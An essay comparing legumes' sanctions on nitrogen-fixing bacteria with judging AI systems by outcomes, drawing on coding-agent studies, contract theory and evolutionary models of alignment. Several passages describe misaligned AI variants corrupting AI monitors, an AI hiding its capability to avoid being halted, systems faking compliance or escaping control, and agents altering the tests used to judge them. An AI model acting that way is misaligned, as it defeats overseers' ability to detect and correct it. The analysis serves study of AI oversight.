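# Sanctioning AI systems on coarse outcomes instead of evaluating their work

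## Why one might judge an AI by its results alone

Outcome-based sanctioning of AI systems means rewarding, restricting or retiring a system according to what its work leads to, without judging the work itself. Peas, soybeans and other legumes treat soil bacteria called rhizobia in a similar way. The plant houses and feeds the bacteria in root nodules, where they turn nitrogen gas into a form it can use. It cuts back supplies to nodules that deliver little nitrogen, without any information about how the bacteria inside them work. Human supervisors of AI systems, by contrast, usually read the code or follow the argument before deciding whether it is any good, which takes time and requires them to understand the work.

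Software reviewers are already short of time. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer had told several hundred engineers to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that a project accepts). Output and the load on each reviewer both roughly doubled, and the share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. But in the sample behind *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of AI agents' pull requests that projects merged without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the rate for human authors. So reviewers can keep up in some places. Judging by results looks most attractive when reviewers cannot follow the work, because extra time would not help them.

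### Terms, and a coding agent as the example

A sanction is a penalty that one party imposes on a partner, or a benefit it withholds, because of what the partner did or failed to deliver. An outcome proxy is a measurable result that stands in for the full value of the work. Inspection means judging the steps, reasoning or content of the work.

A company that uses several coding agents could track how often its engineers revert each agent's changes, that is, undo them after the merge. It could then send fewer tasks to agents with higher revert rates than the others. The revert rate would be the outcome proxy, and the loss of tasks would be the sanction. Nobody would have to inspect the code by reading it before the merge.

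The revert rate is a crude proxy for quality. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly while human review thinned out. But they call such measures "coarse quality proxies" and say that these miss defects, incidents and maintainability.

Rejections and later edits are also unreliable measures of an agent's work. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected pull requests by coding agents and found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7% of them. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplication or inactivity, and the rest had no visible reason. A company that penalised every rejection would therefore penalise agents almost as often for workflow problems as for clear failures. Programmers also edit sound code to add features, as *Will It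 Survive?* (2026) points out, so a later edit doesn't necessarily mean the original code was bad.

Even the direction of a comparison can depend on how it is calculated. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 lines of code and compared agents with humans in many defensible ways. When every line was treated as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across projects showed that programmers modified code by the autonomous agent Devin sooner than human code. Only 3 showed this when the analyses allowed for lines in the same project changing together.

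### What a sanction on an AI system can be

Users can impose the mildest sanctions without any authority, by leaving or no longer paying. A company that runs several systems can route a smaller share of tasks to the one with poor results. An operator can go further and roll the system back to an earlier version, retrain it, suspend it, or retire it. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) adds finer-grained sanctions for agents that collude, such as taking away a tool or a communication channel, or confining an agent to a probationary pool with few counterparties.

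Retraining has no close human parallel, since it alters the offender directly. It can also be fast. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the makers of the coding tool Cursor turn users' responses into reward signals for its coding model and release a retrained version as often as every five hours. One measure they report, how often the agent's edits persist in the codebase, is close to the running example and rose by 2.28% in their test.

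Some of these sanctions affect the system and others its developer. Lost payment hurts the developer, and it affects the system only if the developer responds by changing or withdrawing it. A developer has cheaper options. Idowu and colleagues describe a sanctioned "Model A" whose developer shifts 1% of its parameters and redeploys it as "Model A.1" with a clean reputation. There is no accepted standard for when a modified model counts as a new one. Cartel law can sanction both firms and the people who run them. In an Australian case that they cite, a court fined two waste firms and barred their former chief executives from managing companies for five years. Such a ban still applies when the person moves to another firm, but no comparable sanction yet stays with a model after retraining.

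### Selection and deterrence

Sanctions can work in two ways. The selection effect changes which variants persist, even if no variant foresees the sanctions. The deterrent effect changes the behaviour of an agent that anticipates them. Rhizobia, which are bacteria, are subject only to the selection effect, in that a strain that delivers little nitrogen leaves fewer descendants.

AI systems are subject to selection, because people stop running and building on versions that do badly. Training similarly selects among behaviours within one system. Idowu and colleagues report a simulation in which pricing agents reliably learned to collude until the experimenters added a penalty for high prices to the learning rule. As the penalty grew, collusion fell towards zero.

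There is much less evidence for deterrence. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) built a simulated town of agents running on the Grok model, which could steal, punch, burn buildings, and report other agents to have them sanctioned. Sanctions did not change the behaviour of the agents that received them. In one study, half of the sanctions were followed by another crime from the same agent within about an hour of game time. But a single agent, whose prompt pushed it towards crime, committed at least 86% of the crimes in that study and received 54 of the 57 sanctions, so this was close to the hardest possible test of deterrence. When a signed record made proof more certain, the number of crimes fell in four of five paired runs, so some of the other agents may have been deterred. The researchers had also designed the enforcement system they were testing.

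*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison. Four players receive 20 tokens a round and choose how many to put into a common pot, and in one version they can pay to punish each other. In the last round, humans contributed about twelve tokens more when punishment was available than when it wasn't, while language-model agents of every size tested contributed slightly less. Neither experiment shows that more capable systems will ignore sanctions, but both suggest that anyone using sanctions today should expect them to work by selecting among systems rather than by deterring them.

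### Why human welfare might depend on sanctions

Two papers from November 2026 put far more weight on sanctions than a software company would, and both base their arguments on selection. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) challenges the hope that people and AI will keep needing each other and that their relationship will therefore stay good for both. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both partners a mutualism, so human–AI mutualism, by definition, lasts only while people are better off than they were before AI.

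The next premise is that people stay better off only if they have enough leverage over the AI, or if the AI is sufficiently aligned, meaning it gives enough weight to human welfare. Mohseni derives this from a bargaining model in which people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. An AI that doesn't care about people gives them a share only to keep them productive or to avoid the damage they could do. If θ is the fraction of its output it could produce without them, and γ is the fraction they could make it lose if bargaining broke down, such an AI will accept no human share above 1 − θ + γ. Once people need a larger share than that to live as well as before, the AI won't accept any bargain that gives it to them.

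Mohseni then assumes, without proof, that people will lose their leverage as AI grows more capable. This is the premise most open to dispute. New tasks for people might keep appearing. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that limits on the total amount of AI could leave most people with well-paid jobs even if AI is better at everything, except in a world where energy converts into computing so readily that starving people is profitable. Mohseni answers that what people add to production has to be worth more than the share they need. In a 2024 essay, Matthew Barnett doubts the threat itself, since an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni grants this for an AI that wants nothing people have.

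If the premises hold, mutualism with highly capable AI lasts only as long as the AI stays aligned. The last premise is that it stays aligned only while somebody reliably sanctions misaligned variants, where a sanction is any loss to such a variant, including the loss of customers. Suppose variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves a share *x* to people and keeps 1 − *x*. A misaligned variant leaves nothing, but monitors catch it with probability *q* and take away a fraction σ of its resources. On average it keeps 1 − σ*q*, so misaligned variants spread whenever σ*q* is less than *x*. If aligned variants leave people a fifth of their resources, and a caught variant loses half of what it has, monitors must catch more than 40% of misaligned variants to prevent this.

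Detection gets worse if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, because misaligned monitors do not report misaligned behavior. Suppose detection in the example is 80% when all variants are aligned and falls in proportion to the aligned share. Misaligned variants then die out if they start as less than half the population and take over if they start as more than half. Enforcement can also break down in the model in *Interactive Alignment* (2026), where humans have no control and AI agents have to police one another.

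So Mohseni concludes that, as AI grows more capable, mutualism lasts only while misaligned variants are reliably sanctioned. One can object that developers choose which systems to copy, so the process is more like domestication than natural selection. Mohseni counts those choices as sanctions too. This protects the premise but makes it less informative, since it comes close to meaning that misaligned variants spread unless something stops them. The inequality is still informative.

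The inequality does not specify how the monitors detect misalignment. In the model, a misaligned variant differs from an aligned one in what it leaves to people, which is a result, much as nitrogen is, so it would be enough for monitors to measure only that. But Mohseni shows in a separate result that a capable AI which expects people to halt it will hide its capability, aligned or not, if hiding sacrifices little enough. In that case, anticipation works against the sanction. The monitors in the model also never punish an aligned variant by mistake, which anyone relying on coarse results certainly would. If aligned variants suffer the same loss with probability *f*, the condition for misaligned variants to spread becomes σ(*q* − *f*) < *x*. With a false-alarm rate of 30%, the monitors in the example would have to catch more than 70% of misaligned variants instead of 40%.

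The same gap between hits and false alarms governs the model of Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. An AI instance either spends a fraction *c* of its resources on a service to people or puts everything into its own replication. In each training cycle, with probability *p*, a shared failure strikes all instances of its lineage, and people restore some of them. They restore an instance that served them with probability *s*, and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. Serving people is then a kind of insurance premium, and selection favours paying it only if people aim their help well. For a lineage that cannot restore itself, and that gets nothing from people except restoration, *s* must exceed

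((1 − *p*)*c* + *p*) / ((1 − *p*)*c* + 2*p*).

With a 2% chance of failure and a service that costs 10%, this comes to about 0.855. If people sorted instances correctly 85% of the time, selection would produce no alignment, while perfect sorting would produce aligned behaviour a fifth of the time.

Lo and Zhao also ask what happens when people penalise systems that they judge to be self-directed. A system can respond by complying, by spending resources to look compliant, or by spending resources to escape control. Compliant systems still suffer some penalties by mistake, whereas good imitators suffer none, so a very harsh penalty favours imitation. In their example, where evaluators are wrong 10% of the time, a penalty favours compliance only if it removes between about 12% and 56% of a system's offspring. By their formulas, if a switch to coarse results raised the error rate to 30%, no penalty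 would favour compliance. But if the switch also raised the share of a system's resources needed for imitation from 15% to 20%, penalties between about 23% and 37% would favour compliance. Judging by results could therefore be worthwhile if results are sufficiently harder to fake than appearances to make up for being noisier.

Lo and Zhao end the paper by recommending institutions that evaluate AI behaviour and direct resources to the systems that benefit people, an approach they call targeted reciprocation. Evaluators would have to detect only behaviour and its consequences, as the model makes no reference to a system's inner aims. Lo and Zhao warn that targeting is a public good, since evaluators use their own resources on work that benefits everybody. They describe their thresholds as "theoretical conditions rather than quantitative forecasts", which is fair because nobody has good estimates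 of the quantities involved. Like Mohseni, they assume that AI lineages multiply according to the resources they win, which fits a possible future better than a world in which a few companies decide what to train.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people or systems are under pressure to score well on it. A company that retires coding agents for high revert rates may end up with agents whose low revert rates are weak evidence of good code. A legume relies on one result, nitrogen, which it receives while the nodule is still working. The results of AI work, by contrast, are often noisy or late, and the worst harms may be too rare to count. Are such results reliable enough to justify how much Mohseni and Lo and Zhao rely on sanctions?

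## How legumes punish bacteria by the nitrogen they deliver

A legume takes in rhizobia before they have delivered any nitrogen. Its roots release flavonoids into the soil, and compatible rhizobia respond by releasing molecules called Nod factors. These make a root hair curl around a few bacteria and trap them. The bacteria multiply along a tube that leads into the root, and a nodule grows around them. Inside the nodule's cells, many of the bacteria change into bacteroids, the form that fixes nitrogen by turning nitrogen gas into ammonia. In *Host-imposed control mechanisms in legume–rhizobia symbiosis*, a review of these steps, Porter, Dupin and colleagues (2024) note that one plant can carry hundreds of nodules. Different nodules often house different strains.

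The plant then supplies the bacteroids with carbon compounds made from sugar, mainly malate and succinate, and receives ammonia in return. Fixing one molecule of nitrogen gas uses 16 molecules of ATP, the compound that carries energy inside cells. A strain that fixes less nitrogen can therefore put more carbon into storage and reproduction, while good strains in other nodules keep the plant growing. Biologists call strains that fix less "cheaters", though the word implies no intention.

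A nodule depends on the plant for both carbon and oxygen. The bacteria need oxygen to release energy, and the plant can change how much enters the nodule. When a nodule delivers too little nitrogen, its supply of carbon, oxygen or both declines. Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026), in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, combined new and older measurements to work out what happens next in peas. About 16 days after researchers add the bacteria, nodules with poor strains are smaller and rounder than the others. By 28 days they contain fewer bacteroids, and the other bacteria in them are smaller, a sign of starvation. By 35 days the nodules' cells have lost their shape, and by 56 days the number of living bacteria has collapsed.

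That final collapse matters most for evolution. Pea bacteroids cannot reproduce, so a strain's descendants come from the bacteria that never became bacteroids and return to the soil when the nodule breaks down. At 28 days, sanctions had not reduced the number of these bacteria, and nodules that fixed no nitrogen contained more of them than good nodules did. A sanction that ended early would probably harm a poor strain very little.

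Nobody knows how a shortfall of nitrogen leads the plant to cut a nodule's supplies. In *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, Chen, Raisin and colleagues (2025) suggest that the signal could be ammonia or glutamine, which plants make from ammonia. In *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential*, Underwood and Poole (2026) propose that the hormone abscisic acid might also be involved, since it may affect how much malate a nodule gets. They suggest testing a mutant pea that cannot make the hormone properly. If that pea failed to sanction poor strains, the hormone would be part of the mechanism. For now, biologists study sanctions by changing how much nitrogen a nodule delivers and measuring what happens to the nodule.

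### Signals before infection

The plant would save carbon by keeping poor strains out, and legumes do this to some extent. Many soybeans carry a gene variant called *Rj4* that blocks many of the less helpful strains that turn soybean leaves yellow. Soybeans without the variant accept those strains and do worse. But different genes control the chemical signals that let a strain into the root and its ability to fix nitrogen. Bacteria often gain, lose and exchange these genes, so a strain can keep the right signals while fixing less nitrogen or none. Porter and colleagues therefore think bacteria can exploit selection before infection. Immune responses have the same weakness if they depend on which strain is present rather than how much nitrogen it delivers.

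Westhoek, Field and colleagues (2017), in *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis*, tested whether peas exclude strains of this kind. They compared two strains that were identical except that one had a disabled gene that rhizobia need for fixing nitrogen. They marked the strains so that one would stain blue and the other magenta, added them to pots in ratios of 1:10, 1:1 and 10:1, and counted the nodules of each colour after three weeks. Each strain's share of the nodules almost exactly matched its share of the mixture, which indicates that the peas did not exclude the disabled strain. The slope of the line relating the two shares was 0.99, where 1 means no selection. A difference appeared only after infection, when nodules with the working strain had an average area of 1.20 square millimetres and those with the disabled strain were less than half as large.

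Westhoek and colleagues argue that a plant that excluded cheaters by their signals would need a new adaptation for each mutation that stops a strain from fixing nitrogen. Such mutations can occur in any of several genes, and bacteria reproduce much faster than plants, so plants could not keep up. A response to missing nitrogen works against all of these mutants, including ones that have not arisen yet, and does not rely on honest signals. This is perhaps the best argument for judging AI systems by results as well. Developers can learn which features inspectors look for, but a check on what the work delivers can still catch a failure that no inspector has thought of.

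Waiting for results also has a drawback, because the plant has to build and feed a nodule before it receives anything. A legume can tolerate this because it has many nodules. The peas in this experiment averaged 183 each, so a single failure did them little harm. But peas whose nodules all held the disabled strain weighed only 0.32 grams after five weeks, compared with 0.68 grams for peas with the working strain. A company can similarly limit the harm from a bad coding agent by trying it on a few small tasks, but it loses that protection if it gives an untested agent control of its whole codebase.

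### Bacteria that could not deliver

*Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism* (Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues, 2003) reported an experiment on soybeans carrying a strain of bacteria that normally fixes nitrogen. The researchers replaced the air around the nodules with a mixture of argon and oxygen, which left the bacteria no nitrogen to fix. They did this to whole plants, to half of a root system, and to individual nodules. The bacteria's reproductive success fell by about half, even though only the lack of nitrogen gas had stopped them from fixing nitrogen. Measurements also suggested that the plant had reduced the oxygen supply to these nodules, although Porter and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that this caused the fall in reproduction.

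In the smaller-scale versions of the experiment, the rest of the plant could still get nitrogen, so a plant-wide nitrogen shortage cannot easily explain the result. The bacteria were also unchanged and would have fixed nitrogen if any had been available to them. The plant therefore responds to how much nitrogen it receives, regardless of the reason. Under a similar rule, a coding agent would lose work whether it failed at an impossible task or did a possible one badly.

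The experiment also counts against a simpler explanation, which Underwood and Poole discuss as a source–sink system. Fixing nitrogen takes so much energy that a productive nodule uses up carbon quickly, and carbon might flow to wherever the plant's tissues use it fastest. Good nodules would then receive more carbon even if the plant didn't respond to nitrogen. But a strain that used its carbon to multiply and fixed no nitrogen could draw as much carbon as a good strain, so a system that rewarded energy use would favour cheaters. A company would create the same problem if it gave the most computing power to whichever agent used the most.

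Underwood and Poole consider this explanation inconsistent with earlier experiments, including the one with argon. In argon, the nitrogen-fixing enzyme still uses energy but produces hydrogen instead of ammonia. Porter and colleagues treat this as a limitation, since a real cheater would save the energy. But it helps with the source–sink question, because the bacteria fared worse even though their nodules were still spending energy on the enzyme, which suggests that the plant responds to nitrogen.

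Real strains usually deliver some nitrogen, but less than they could. Kiers, Rousseau and Denison (2006), in *Measured sanctions*, adjusted the amount of nitrogen gas so that rhizobia fixed about 1%, 17%, 33%, 50% or 100% of what they could. The more they fixed, the better they reproduced, so the severity of the sanction seems to vary with the shortfall. Sanctions also became harsher when the researchers added nitrate, a form of nitrogen that roots can take up directly. The plant then needed the bacteria less, though they were performing no worse.

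Chen and colleagues found something similar in barrel medic, a small relative of alfalfa. They compared ordinary plants with three other groups: plants with a strain that could not fix nitrogen, plants with a good strain in nitrogen-free air, and plants with a good strain and plenty of nitrogen fertiliser. Nodules in those three groups turned pale because they contained less of the red protein that carries oxygen to the bacteria. Fertiliser thus had some of the same effects on nodules with a good strain as a failure to fix nitrogen. How a plant treats a nodule depends on how much nitrogen the nodule delivers and how much the plant needs it at the time.

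### Comparison across the root system

A legume could cut back every nodule that delivers less than a fixed amount of nitrogen, or it could cut back nodules that deliver less than its other nodules, which biologists call conditional sanctioning. In 2021, Westhoek and others in the same Oxford laboratory found strong evidence for conditional sanctioning in peas. They paired a bacterial strain of intermediate quality with either a better strain or one that fixed no nitrogen. The peas sanctioned the intermediate strain only when the better one was available, as Underwood and colleagues recount. According to Cherwell, a student newspaper at Oxford, the peas also did not simply allocate sugar in proportion to the nitrogen supplied.

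This appears to conflict with the graded response in soybeans. The two plants may differ, but timing could also explain the conflict. Underwood and colleagues found that sanctioned intermediate nodules still contained more bacteroids than nodules that had never fixed nitrogen. They suggest that a pea keeps feeding an intermediate nodule for a while before sanctioning it. If better strains keep their full supply for longer, even an all-or-nothing cut would look graded in a final count of the bacteria.

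Underwood and Poole then tested how finely peas discriminate between strains and how far the comparison extends. They used three strains with nearly identical genes. One fixed about 67% as much nitrogen as the best strain, and the other about 43%. These figures are approximate, since an earlier measurement had put the weakest strain at about 30%. They grew the peas for 28 days and measured the five largest nodules of each strain, using size to indicate how much carbon a nodule had received.

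The 67% strain formed smaller nodules next to the best strain than it did on its own, but its nodules were not significantly smaller next to the 43% strain. The 43% strain formed smaller nodules next to either of the others, while the size of the best strain's nodules did not depend on its neighbours. So a strain could lose support on one plant and keep it on another, even though its ability to fix nitrogen was the same. Peas responded to gaps of 33 and 24 percentage points, which are smaller than the gap in the 2021 experiment. Underwood and Poole do not claim that peas would respond to even smaller gaps, and a strain that fixed slightly less nitrogen than its neighbours might not be punished.

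Researchers divided the roots of each pea plant between two pots to find out whether nodules compete only with those nearby. In some plants each strain had a pot to itself, and in others both pots contained both strains. The difference in size between nodules of the good and poor strains was almost the same either way, so a poor strain gains little or nothing from being far away from good ones. The plant's response therefore covers the whole root system, but the experiment cannot distinguish whether the plant compares the output of nodules directly or holds each nodule to a threshold that depends on the plant's overall supply of nitrogen and carbon.

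Comparing nodules with one another has an advantage over holding them to a fixed standard. A week of cloudy weather reduces the output of every nodule, and a plant with a fixed standard could punish all of them, which would make its nitrogen shortage worse. Economists study the same idea as relative performance evaluation, in which an employer judges workers against one another.

It also has a serious weakness, as another of Underwood and Poole's experiments showed. They mixed the best strain with the 43% strain in ratios from 1:9 to 9:1. The more nodules the weaker strain occupied, the larger its nodules grew, and its share of the nodules explained 73% of the variation between plants in the size of its nodules. Where it filled most of the root system, its nodules were almost as large as good ones. Underwood and Poole's explanation is that a plant with few good nodules cannot get enough nitrogen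 from them alone, so it has to keep feeding the poor ones.

This result matters to farmers, who sometimes add a good strain to soil that already contains many poor ones. Sanctions will not help the new strain much if it gets into too few nodules. A company that compares its coding agents only with one another would face a similar problem if most of them were equally poor. In Mohseni's model of AI, misaligned variants are also protected once they are common, but there it is because they corrupt the monitoring. In peas, a majority can escape sanctions even when nothing has corrupted the signal, because the plant cannot do without those bacteria.

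### Punishment or automatic feedback

Some biologists doubt that legumes have evolved to punish bacteria at all. In *Economic contract theory tests models of mutualism*, Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues (2010) compare two explanations for why cheaters do badly. One is that hosts have evolved costly punishment. The other is partner fidelity feedback, in which a symbiont that helps its host automatically benefits from the host's success, and one that harms it suffers from the host's decline. Using a model based on the economics of employment contracts, they found that costly punishment is unlikely to evolve from scratch. They also argue that the published data on legumes fit partner fidelity feedback but not punishment.

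In *Reply to Kiers et al*, Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues (2011) summarise and answer objections that Kiers and three colleagues raised in a letter that year. One objection was that many partners share a single host, so good and bad strains would benefit alike if the only reward were a healthier plant. Weyl and colleagues answer that plants are made of separate parts and routinely withdraw resources from a damaged or unproductive shoot, flower or root. A plant that treats a nodule like any other part of itself will cut back the unproductive ones without needing a special adaptation for dealing with cheaters.

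Kiers and colleagues also wrote that the plant's response is just an efficient way of distributing resources, and that the harm to the bacteria is a side effect. Weyl and colleagues agree, but they call the response partner fidelity feedback, while Kiers and colleagues call it a sanction. Much of the dispute is therefore about words. Weyl and colleagues reserve "sanction" for a host that infers how its partner has behaved and is committed to punishing it, even if doing so does not benefit the host at the time.

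The dispute is also partly about substance. Weyl and colleagues' explanation predicts that a plant will shut down good nodules when it can get enough nitrogen from the soil, since those nodules are no longer worth the carbon it gives them. The harsher sanctions under added nitrate in the 2006 soybean experiment fit this prediction, as do the pale nodules that Chen and colleagues saw after adding fertiliser. Both explanations predict that cheaters reproduce less, so that finding does not favour either one. Weyl and colleagues also point out that the argon experiment assumes that roots cannot sense nitrogen gas. If they could, the soybeans might have been responding to the air rather than to the bacteria.

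For anyone who wants to copy the legume, the origin of the response matters less than whether the plant gains or loses by it. Westhoek and colleagues observe that natural selection can favour sanctions only if they save the plant's resources, and cutting off a poor nodule does save carbon. A customer who stops paying for a useless AI system likewise saves money. But the legume gives us no reason to expect people to impose sanctions that leave them worse off, such as a developer's withdrawal of a profitable system that harms others. It also doesn't solve the public-goods problem that Lo and Zhao raise, because the plant that sanctions a nodule keeps the carbon it saves.

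### Why poor strains persist

Poor strains are common in many soils, though they would be rare if sanctions worked perfectly. Akçay and Simms (2011) offer one explanation in *Negotiation, Sanctions, and Context Dependency in the Legume-Rhizobium Mutualism*. In their model, the nodule has some control over how much carbon it gets, whereas most accounts assume that the plant has full control.

The model has one plant with two nodules. The flows of carbon and nitrogen between the plant and each nodule fluctuate slightly at random. If a fluctuation makes both partners grow faster, the change persists, and if it makes both grow more slowly, the old flows return. If one partner gains and the other loses, the loser stops the exchange, and neither benefits from it until one gives way. Bacterial strains that hold out longer get better terms, so the plant gets less from them.

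How long the plant can hold out depends on what it gets from the other nodule in the meantime. If that nodule goes on as before, the less cooperative strain always grows faster, and the plant has no effective sanction. The plant can do better if it redirects carbon to the other nodule and receives extra nitrogen in return. Akçay and Simms compare this to a manager who hires substitute workers during a strike. Cooperative strains then grow faster than uncooperative ones on the same plant if they are sufficiently better at supplying extra nitrogen at short notice. Similarly, a company can more easily suspend one coding agent if another can take over its work.

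Even then, sanctions do not keep cooperative strains common in the population. Let *w*(C, U) be the growth of a cooperative nodule that shares a plant with an uncooperative one, and define the other combinations in the same way. Where sanctions work, the model gives the order

*w*(U, U) > *w*(C, U) > *w*(U, C) > *w*(C, C).

Suppose these four values are 4, 3, 2 and 1, where only the order comes from the model. When the two strains share a plant, the cooperative strain grows at 3 and the uncooperative strain at 2, so the sanction works. But in a population where almost all strains are cooperative, most nodules share a plant with another cooperative nodule and grow at only 1, because the plant can rely on either nodule while holding out for more from the other. A rare uncooperative strain grows at 2, so it spreads. Once it is common, it grows at 4, and a rare cooperative strain cannot return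 because it grows at only 3.

Weyl and colleagues propose, in place of sanctions, a feedback in which rhizobia also benefit from the growth of the whole plant. In Akçay and Simms's model, cooperative strains can persist if this benefit is strong enough and if the strains that accept worse terms also supply more extra nitrogen. They conclude that both feedback and sanctions may be necessary. Their model depends on bacteria having some control over the exchange, and biologists know little about how that would work. But it offers an explanation for an otherwise puzzling experiment in which some barrel medic plants did worse with two strains than with either strain alone.

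Poor strains can also survive for simpler reasons. Sanctions usually reduce the supply to a poor nodule but don't stop it. A poor strain can also share a nodule with a good one, although Underwood and colleagues found that peas then sanction the whole nodule, so both strains suffer. And the plant always has to invest before it gets anything back. *Carbon allocation and competition maintain variation in plant root mutualisms* calls such relationships "pay-first, evaluate-later". In its model, good and poor partners can coexist even when hosts strongly favour the good ones, as long as cooperation takes few resources.

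Some strains seem to escape the plant's control altogether. Porter and colleagues give the example of USDA61, which forms many nodules on soybeans but fixes little nitrogen. Some of its relatives produce rhizobitoxine, a toxin that turns the plant's leaves yellow. Bacteria may also interfere with the plant's response. Rhizobia that disrupt the plant hormone ethylene can accumulate more resources in their nodules, and a strain that did this well enough could keep its supplies without delivering much nitrogen.

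Nobody has directly tested how much these escapes matter in the long run. Westhoek and colleagues mention a soybean experiment in which bacteria that fixed no nitrogen had lost no fitness after five weeks. They propose growing successive generations of legumes in the same soil, starting with a mixture of good and useless strains, to see how quickly the useless ones disappear. That would show whether smaller nodules on one plant lead to fewer useless bacteria in the soil, as most of the experiments assume.

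### What makes nitrogen a good signal

Sanctions work as well as they do in legumes partly because nitrogen has several convenient properties, and the results of AI work have only some of them.

| Property | Nitrogen from a nodule | Results of AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Valuable in itself | The plant uses the nitrogen to grow. | Sometimes: a cured patient is valuable in itself, but a low revert rate is only a sign of good code. |
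| Hard to counterfeit | A strain has to fix nitrogen in order to deliver it. | Often not: a system may be able to change the tests or records that people judge it by. |
| Continuous | Output can take any value between nothing and the maximum. | Sometimes: running time varies continuously, but a crash either happens or doesn't. |
| Prompt | Nitrogen arrives while the nodule is still working, and poor nodules are smaller within weeks. | Sometimes: a failed build shows up in minutes, but badly structured code may cause trouble years later. |
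| Separate for each partner | Each nodule delivers its own nitrogen and usually houses one strain. | Often not: several agents and people may have worked on the same product. |

The amount of nitrogen a nodule delivers also doesn't show how much carbon the nodule used to produce it. Strains differ in how much nitrogen they fix per unit of carbon. Some rhizobia put part of their carbon into a storage compound that helps them survive in the soil. When researchers disabled this storage in one strain, bean plants received more nitrogen and the nodules grew about twice as large. Sanctions could act against that hoarding because it reduced the nitrogen supply. A strain that delivered as much nitrogen as its neighbours but used more carbon might not be punished at all, unless the plant also responds to carbon use in some way biologists have not yet found. People who judge AI systems can at least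 see the computing bill, but a result such as the revert rate leaves out the hours colleagues spent checking and correcting the work before the merge.

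## What a noisy result reveals about hidden conduct

A coding agent that skips its tests will often produce a change that works, and a careful agent will sometimes produce one that engineers have to revert. The company sees the revert but not how much care the agent took. Economists call this a hidden-action problem. A principal wants a worker to do something that takes effort, such as checking its output, but can observe only a result *x*, which depends on both the worker's conduct *a* and luck.

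Buyers of AI services already face this problem. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) points out that a provider can secretly send requests to a cheaper model. A customer who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the provider did this or the better model made a mistake.

### Paying for evidence of care

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out how pay should depend on the result. If the worker dislikes risk and the principal is indifferent to it, the best contract satisfies

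1/*u*′(*w*(*x*)) = λ + μ · *f*ₐ(*x*|*a*) / *f*(*x*|*a*).

*w*(*x*) is the worker's pay after result *x*, and *u*′ is the value to the worker of one more unit of pay. That value falls as pay rises, so the left-hand side grows with pay. On the right, *f*(*x*|*a*) is the probability of result *x* under conduct *a*, and *f*ₐ(*x*|*a*) is the rate at which that probability changes as the worker takes more care. Their ratio is positive for results that care makes more likely and negative for results that care makes less likely. The constant λ ensures that the worker will accept the contract, and the constant μ reflects how costly it is to make the worker willing to take care. If the principal could see the conduct, μ would be zero and pay would be the same after every result.

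The right-hand side does not include the result's value to the principal, so pay should depend on how strongly the result indicates care. A good result earns a bonus only if care makes that result more likely.

Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives a simpler version for a worker who chooses between high and low effort. The ratio in the condition becomes 1 − *f*(*x*|low)/*f*(*x*|high), which depends only on the likelihood ratio, or how much more probable the result is under one kind of conduct than the other. Suppose a careful coding agent succeeds on 90% of tasks and a careless one on 80%. The expression is 1 − 0.8/0.9, or about 0.11, for a success and 1 − 0.2/0.1, or −1, for a failure. A failure should move 1/*u*′ nine times as far as a success does, because failures are much better evidence of which agent did the work.

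A better result can justify lower pay. Suppose a careful agent scores about 95 on an easy batch of tasks and 70 on a hard one, while a careless agent scores 90 and 65. If the company can't tell which batch was easy, a score of 90 is evidence of carelessness and a score of 70 is evidence of care. Economists usually rule this out by assuming what *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) calls the monotone likelihood-ratio property, under which better results are always stronger evidence of good conduct. Anyone who ranks AI systems by raw success rate makes the same assumption, which can fail when tasks vary a lot in difficulty.

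The company would benefit from knowing which batch was easy. Under what economists call the informativeness principle, an additional signal *y* can improve the contract if and only if it carries information about conduct that *x* does not. The signal has no value if, once *x* is known, the probability of *y* is the same whatever the worker did. Holmström gives the example of a repairman whose machine can break down because of a part outside his control. If the owner can find out which part failed, he should pay the repairman more for the same running time when the fault wasn't the repairman's. A software company could similarly record whether engineers reverted a change because it was faulty or because their plans had changed.

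The principle also applies to the size of a loss. A good lock makes a burglary less likely but may not affect how much a burglar takes. In that case, the best insurance policy has a fixed deductible and covers the rest of the loss. Likewise, if carelessness makes bugs more frequent but chance determines how much damage each one does, a company should penalise a coding agent equally for minor and severe bugs. The penalty should grow with the damage only if carelessness also makes bugs more damaging.

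Holmström proved that any informative signal, however noisy, has some value if it costs nothing to collect and use. So a crude measure such as the revert rate can be worth using even when a company has much better evidence. How much the company can learn from it depends on the number of tasks.

### How many tasks it takes

Suppose the company wants to punish no more than 5% of careful agents and catch 90% of careless ones. Over *n* independent tasks, an agent's share of successes is roughly normally distributed around its true rate *p*, with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). That is 0.3/√*n* for the careful agent and 0.4/√*n* for the careless one. A normal variable falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean 5% of the time, and less than 1.282 above it 90% of the time. The cutoff for punishment must therefore equal both

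0.9 − 1.645 × 0.3/√*n* and 0.8 + 1.282 × 0.4/√*n*.

Setting these equal gives √*n* ≈ 10.06, so the company needs about 100 tasks. With a careless rate *q*, the general formula is

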